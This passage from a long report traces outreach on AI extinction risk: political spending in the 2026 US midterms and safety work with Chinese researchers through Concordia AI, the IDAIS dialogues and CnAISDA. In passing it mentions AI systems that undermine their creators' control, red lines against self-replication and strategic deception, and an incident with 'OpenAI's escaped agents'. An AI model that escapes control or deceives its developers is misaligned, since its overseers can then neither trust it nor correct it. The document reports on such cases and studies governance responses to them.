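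Britain shows that campaigning about extinction risk doesn't have to divide the parties. ControlAI's supporters come from every large party, and the main division has been between backbenchers and ministers. No British party leader has committed strongly to dismissing the danger, so voters have had no such lead to follow. If outreach alone polarised the issue, there should be some sign of it in Westminster.

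### Paid fellows and "doomers"

Opponents also attack the people who warn about AI. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows with technical knowledge to advise congressional offices and federal agencies on AI, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the fellows could shift attention from present harms to licensing rules that would protect established AI companies, some of which had personal or financial ties to Open Philanthropy.

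Horizon answered that its purpose was to supply expertise, not to promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' work. Bordelon's evidence of who paid for the posts was much stronger than the evidence of what the fellows changed. Congress has few technical experts, so outside fellowships fill a need. But a donor who believes AI could end humanity and pays for advisers on AI should expect people to ask about the connection, even if nobody gives the advisers instructions.

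This controversy came from quiet work with officials, the kind of outreach that Alex Flint had thought safer than a public campaign. A group that avoids the public can still lose credibility, because unadvertised influence looks worse when a reporter finds it. ControlAI's method of asking for public signatures has an advantage because it is done openly.

Critics often call anyone who warns about extinction a "doomer". The word covers both Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% and wants more safety testing. Opponents who use it tie moderates to the most extreme people in their movement, which is what Simpson and colleagues warned about. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that described concern about AI risk as a cult. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts,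 Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) treated that September's protests as a staged panic. Nobody appears to have tested whether such labels change what AI researchers or voters believe.

### Money in the midterms

In August 2025 Andreessen and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single, light federal law on AI to replace state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network raised $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its political arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

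In two published counts, supporters of AI regulation spent more on the midterms than the industry's side. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Public First, which favours regulation, spent more than $63 million, and that Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent at least $54 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings on direct election spending and counts $44.4 million by committees that favour regulation and $27.9 million by those on the industry's side.

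| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of how much either side's money mattered. Its best-known success was defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent almost twice as much to help him. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047. Two smaller groups that oppose the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost.

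In the general election, the industry's support began to look like a liability. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in several states after campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But a national swing to the Democrats would have hurt Republicans anyway. Opposition to data centres also has more to do with electricity bills and local disruption than with extinction, so the results are not a mandate for MIRI's policies.

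Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. If that continues, supporters of AI safety in Congress will increasingly be Democrats, whatever the campaigners intend.

### Would the opposition have come anyway?

The cryptocurrency industry's political committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections in pursuit of lighter regulation, even though nobody was warning that cryptocurrency could wipe out humanity. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of punishing opponents and rewarding friends in both parties (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Meta set up its own committee, partly to fight state AI laws. These companies would probably have opposed any law that was costly to them, including one about privacy or jobs.

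One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and praised investment in American technology without mentioning AI directly, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The super PAC targeted Bores after he wrote a law, and there is no sign that a quieter campaign for it would have spared him.

Outreach contributed more to the personal attacks. Andreessen could hardly have written about a cult of AI risk if nobody had publicised the risk, and the extinction statement probably influenced when he published his essay. Outreach also contributed indirectly to the industry's spending, to the extent that it helped produce the laws the industry is fighting. But a group that campaigns successfully for binding rules can't avoid that kind of opposition.

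Accepting money from an AI company was easier to avoid. Anthropic's donations let critics say that Public First serves a company that wants to burden its rivals. Politico's sources had raised the same suspicion about the fellows in 2023. The opposing network also depends on money from OpenAI's president, although OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements by September 2026. AI researchers at either company now have an employer, or an employer's president, with money in the dispute. They may judge a warning partly by which company stands to gain from it, even if an independent university centre issued it.

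## Outreach to AI researchers in languages other than English

Campaigns in Washington and Westminster can restrain only companies subject to American and British law. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have models nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) points out that American companies can't slow down unless China does too. If one country adopts a safety rule and another rejects it, the rule may mainly give the second country the lead.

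Chinese AI researchers read and publish papers in English, so technical results about AI safety reach them without special help. But they mostly teach, advise officials and talk to journalists in Chinese. Their advice is influential because academics are one of the main sources of policy ideas for China's leaders, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

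The two research communities may also be losing contact with each other. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that several Chinese scientific organisations shunned the 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, after it refused papers from some Chinese scholars because of American sanctions. If that continues, English-language conferences will become a less effective way to reach Chinese researchers.

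### CSER's partners and Russell's readers

CSER, whose Mandarin-speaking staff Larks had seen as an asset, worked directly with Chinese researchers. In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two Cambridge colleagues, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu, published a paper on AI ethics with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Liu Zhe of Peking University. They argued that misunderstandings damage trust between East Asia and the West more than people suppose, and they recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

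Zeng has since signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He also runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models. But he led the drafting of a set of AI principles in Beijing in 2019, so he was already interested when CSER found him. Finding such a partner was useful, but it isn't evidence that CSER changed his mind.

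The influence of books is easier to trace. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, leaders of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), endorsed the Chinese edition, and Zhang discussed it with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, who both advised the government on AI strategy, published an article on the risks of AGI. They based their summary of possible safeguards on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

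This is unusually direct evidence that English-language work on AI risk reached people who advise the Chinese government. It doesn't show that officials acted on the article, and Huang and Gao noted that AGI safety got little attention in China. In early 2022, many Chinese safety researchers were still working on making systems reliable or understandable, and few were working on giving them the right goals.

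### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former FHI affiliate, founded Concordia AI in Beijing in 2020. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it as a social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). Concordia organised an early series of Chinese lectures on alignment, with speakers including Paul Christiano, Max Tegmark and Jacob Steinhardt, and translated English papers to publicise the series.

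Concordia AI also informs foreigners about AI safety work in China. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models and named 11 research groups that wrote many of them. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Such reports are useful to anyone answering the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety.

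Concordia's most concrete achievement is probably a risk management framework that it wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework gives developers warning signs and red lines for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception. In an accompanying report, researchers tested 18 leading models against these criteria. Although the framework is only guidance, it means that a major Chinese laboratory has endorsed a detailed account of how AI might escape control.

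Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is growing, since its own influence depends on that work, but it also publishes discouraging results. In May 2026 it reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described a voluntary safety pledge that had grown from 17 Chinese companies to 22, but found the companies' disclosures fairly generic. The pledge's new version also no longer explicitly mentioned AI agents.

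### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, began as a project of the safety research group FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024 (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). Scientists and policy experts meet privately for a few days and sign a joint statement. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* compares such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which nobody officially represents a government.

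The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main message | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries should coordinate safety research and governance | Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark |
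| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should build AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction | Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Zhipu (now Z.ai), ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" that needs emergency agreements and ways to verify safety claims | Zhipu's chief scientist, former Irish president Mary Robinson |
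| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their creators' control | Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a co-founder of Stepfun |
| London, 2026 | States should work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Zhang Ya-Qin |

Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five statements. Senior people from Chinese AI companies have also joined the dialogues, and their signatures are more surprising. Signatories may demand less when they speak at home, though. The Oxford statement called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, but Concordia AI reported that he later suggested a tenth at a Concordia forum in Shanghai.

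After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is weak evidence that the scientists persuaded the officials, who may have already agreed with them. Premier Li Qiang had called human control of AI a red line at Davos that January (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*).

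In autumn 2026 Concordia reported changes at two companies whose staff had signed in Beijing. ByteDance had a new safety department, and Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Nothing links either decision to the dialogues, and the models had become far more capable by then, which could also explain the changes. The statements' influence is easier to trace through citations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites two of them, which at least shows that people outside the field had read them.

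Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash first met in 1957, and the first treaty it is credited with influencing came six years later. The comparison is a fair reason to be patient with the dialogues, but Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice meeting.

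### How China got a safety institute

The best evidence that international contact had an effect in China concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports.

In their account, Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. The extinction statement, the first IDAIS meeting and Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park made the worry more respectable. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, which gave the Chinese scientists a model. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to Tegmark's comments about a possible Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid to become that institute,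 and the eventual result was a network that included many of them. Its builders included Yao, Zeng and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements.

Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment, whose president signed the Venice statement, so the research isn't wholly independent of the dialogues, but it does cover CnAISDA's limits. In mid-2025 CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not seem set up to test models. The government may have backed CnAISDA mostly to get a seat at international meetings. Outreach helped to create an organisation whose members take catastrophic risk seriously, but it is much less clear that this made Chinese AI any safer.

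Official statements have changed since then. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). A few days later the United States and China agreed to continue an official dialogue on AI, and Washington proposed that each country notify the other of dangerous incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

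China's foreign ministry was answering questions about public warnings from American AI researchers, including Jacob Coxon, which were in English and which no research group had adapted for a Chinese audience. OpenAI's escaped agents had also given both governments a concrete incident to worry about. The dialogues may have helped by ensuring that some Chinese advisers already understood the argument, but that effect is hard to measure.

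### Different training, different expectations

Chinese policymakers still rank the dangers differently. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Chan writes that Chinese AI companies have less computing power and think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), in which four analysts discuss the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese laboratories that treat safety largely as complying with rules, and regulators who focus on controlling content.

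Surveys of researchers once found nearly the reverse. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years. The median for researchers educated in North America was 74 years, and Europeans were in between. The gap between China and the United States was slightly larger, at 28 years against 76.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Many of the researchers educated in Asia were probably working in America by 2016, and Chan describes company founders and officials a decade later. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume that Chinese researchers need foreigners to persuade them that AI could surpass people. They may need more convincing that this would be dangerous, or that slowing down wouldn't just leave China behind.

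In the 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, researchers educated in China trusted Chinese technology companies more than researchers educated in the West did. A proposal that relies on Western companies or governments to enforce safety could therefore lose support among Chinese researchers, even those who accept that the risk is real. Both surveys covered only conference authors, so they are weak evidence about researchers who publish only in Chinese.

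### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually say "safety" when they mean preventing accidents or loss of control, and "security" when they mean keeping attackers out.

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". Either translation would leave out part of what the party seems to have meant. Someone who has read Bostrom may think "safety" means a promise to guard against rogue AI, while "security" makes the goal sound like a plan to protect computer networks and the state. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In a later newspaper article, a provincial official called for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

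The problem also arises when English texts are translated into Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Britain's AI Safety Institute did not need a new Chinese name when it became the AI Security Institute in 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require an *anquan* assessment, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. A Chinese engineer who hears that a foreign institute wants more *anquan* testing may therefore think of censorship before superintelligence.

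CnAISDA's name shows that translation can change emphasis. The Chinese name, roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first, as Chinese officials would expect. The English name puts safety first, as the other safety institutes would prefer.

Some translators avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, writes "safety/security" throughout, which is clumsy but faithful to the Chinese. A research group would probably do better to name the danger, because "loss of human control" is much harder to misunderstand than a request for more *anquan*.

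### The argument for waiting

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the best-known argument against translating too soon. Todd, who spoke some Chinese, wrote *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018) after a year of research on effective altruism in China. He thought most translation should wait, especially into languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, which should wait longest.

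His main concern was "lock-in", because a first impression is hard to correct. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about taking a well-paid job to donate the salary, although it had repeatedly said that this was rarely the best option. Translated terms can be hard to change too. An early Chinese translation of "effective altruism" suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible term for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese name of the *Resident Evil* computer games.

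Todd also thought mass media coverage was a poor way to start in any language, because it oversimplifies difficult ideas and can't be withdrawn. He suggested talking to a few people with relevant expertise, building a community of about 100, and only then writing materials and testing them on its members. Outreach to the general public would come last, preferably through books or podcasts. He cited as support a survey in which effective altruists had most often come to the movement through someone they knew. The survey mostly covered people in countries with plenty of English-language material, so it is weaker evidence about places where almost nobody has heard of the subject.

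Rivalry between governments adds a risk that Todd didn't discuss. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down and, in the same essay, said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A Chinese researcher could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep China in second place. A Western research group that repeats Amodei's call in Chinese will face the same suspicion, even if it has no connection with Anthropic.

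The Chinese state also decides how far a public argument can go. A Chinese branch of PauseAI could hardly march past DeepSeek's offices, and collecting legislators' signatures, as ControlAI does, would make no sense in a one-party system. University presidents are usually party officials. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a Chinese scientist who stays silent about extinction risk is unworried or careful, or whether one who speaks up has official encouragement.

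Researchers can speak more frankly than this suggests, at least if they have Yao's standing. Few Western scientists have been blunter in front of their own government than Yao was at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he told the audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

### Answers to Todd

If a group delays outreach in a language, others may introduce its ideas first. This happened in German with longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority. German newspapers had already covered it, mostly unfavourably, when a supporter began translating texts about it. A group may be able to wait for the right translator in a small or closed field, but AI has been in the news everywhere since ChatGPT.

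Others argued that the audience was too large to ignore. *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a question on the EA Forum, proposed translating an introductory safety course into Mandarin because China has a strong AI industry and many of its people don't speak English. This is a good argument for teaching materials, which reach students who have chosen to study the subject, but a weaker one for a publicity campaign.

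The Chinese work that seems to have gone best mostly followed Todd's advice. Concordia had local staff and dealt with experts. Russell was an eminent computer scientist, his book was long, and leading Chinese researchers recommended it. Todd later wrote that his post might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and that he should have stressed the importance of expanding into new languages once a capable native-speaking team existed.

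Chinese researchers now do much of the work on AI safety, which is the best answer to the fear that it is a foreign campaign. They have written surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, a test that covers catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University has published a Chinese book on the risks of superintelligence. The heads of BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory are among the Chinese scientists who speak most about safety, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In March 2026 the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, told a new AI standards group that he chairs to anticipate frontier risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

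Because Chinese AI safety research has grown, a Chinese official who wants to know whether AI could escape control can ask a Chinese scientist. Outreach may not have caused this growth, since Chinese models improved quickly over the same years and anyone who builds powerful models has practical reasons to study how they fail.

### French, Spanish and Japanese

Groups elsewhere have also relied on local researchers. In France, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA helped lead a call for international red lines on AI during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call, titled *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in French, gathered more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its demands resemble those of the Beijing dialogue, but governments haven't agreed to any such red lines.

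The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, whose researchers come from Spain and Latin America, writes policy proposals in Spanish on AI and on food supplies after a nuclear or volcanic winter. In Japan, AI researchers founded the AI Alignment Network in 2023 and helped run an international safety conference in Tokyo the following year. These groups are much smaller than the network around Tsinghua, and there is little evidence yet of what they have changed. They are less likely to be seen as foreign agents than a Western group in Beijing, and they can criticise their governments openly.

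*New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), from CHAI, the research centre Stuart Russell founded, lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions of his book. The Ukrainian title is a nearly literal translation, while the Korean title is a question about how to make AI that coexists with people. The Turkish title means "Artificial Intelligence for Humanity", which doesn't suggest a book about risk, though the subtitle mentions the control problem.

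### When machines can translate

Good machine translation has made publishing translations much less valuable than it was in 2018. A researcher in Seoul or São Paulo can get an English essay in their own language within seconds, so a small group no longer needs to pay translators to make its work readable. The Future of Life Institute says that some of the French and German pages on its website are machine-generated.

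This also weakens Todd's case for delay. Even if a group doesn't publish in Chinese, readers can put its English articles through translation software, which may produce bad terms. If those terms are going to spread anyway, it makes sense to publish a short glossary early, after native-speaking researchers have checked it. That would cost far less than translating a book.

Software also can't determine which meaning of *anquan* a politician intended if the politician left it vague. A Chinese reader who asks a chatbot to explain a text, rather than translate it, may get an official interpretation. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* describes a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model that answered politically sensitive questions with standard government language. AI risk isn't usually as sensitive in China, but criticism of the government's AI policy could be.

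Local messengers still seem to be valuable, even though anyone can now translate a long technical document like the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, by Fudan researchers Liu and Yuan (2026), explained the findings, and ZDNet Korea covered the report under a headline about AI escaping human control (*인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보* (2026)). Local writers gave their readers a reason to open a report they would probably never have looked for.

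The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that American researchers who presented AI risks at forums in Shanghai and Beijing had some of their most useful conversations in corridors and over meals. Their account may be biased, since people who have just made a long trip tend to think it was worthwhile, but it agrees with the history of CnAISDA, in which the decisive people had met foreign scientists repeatedly and also had influence with their own government. A machine can translate what those scientists wrote, but a Chinese minister deciding whether to believe it will probably ask someone like Yao.
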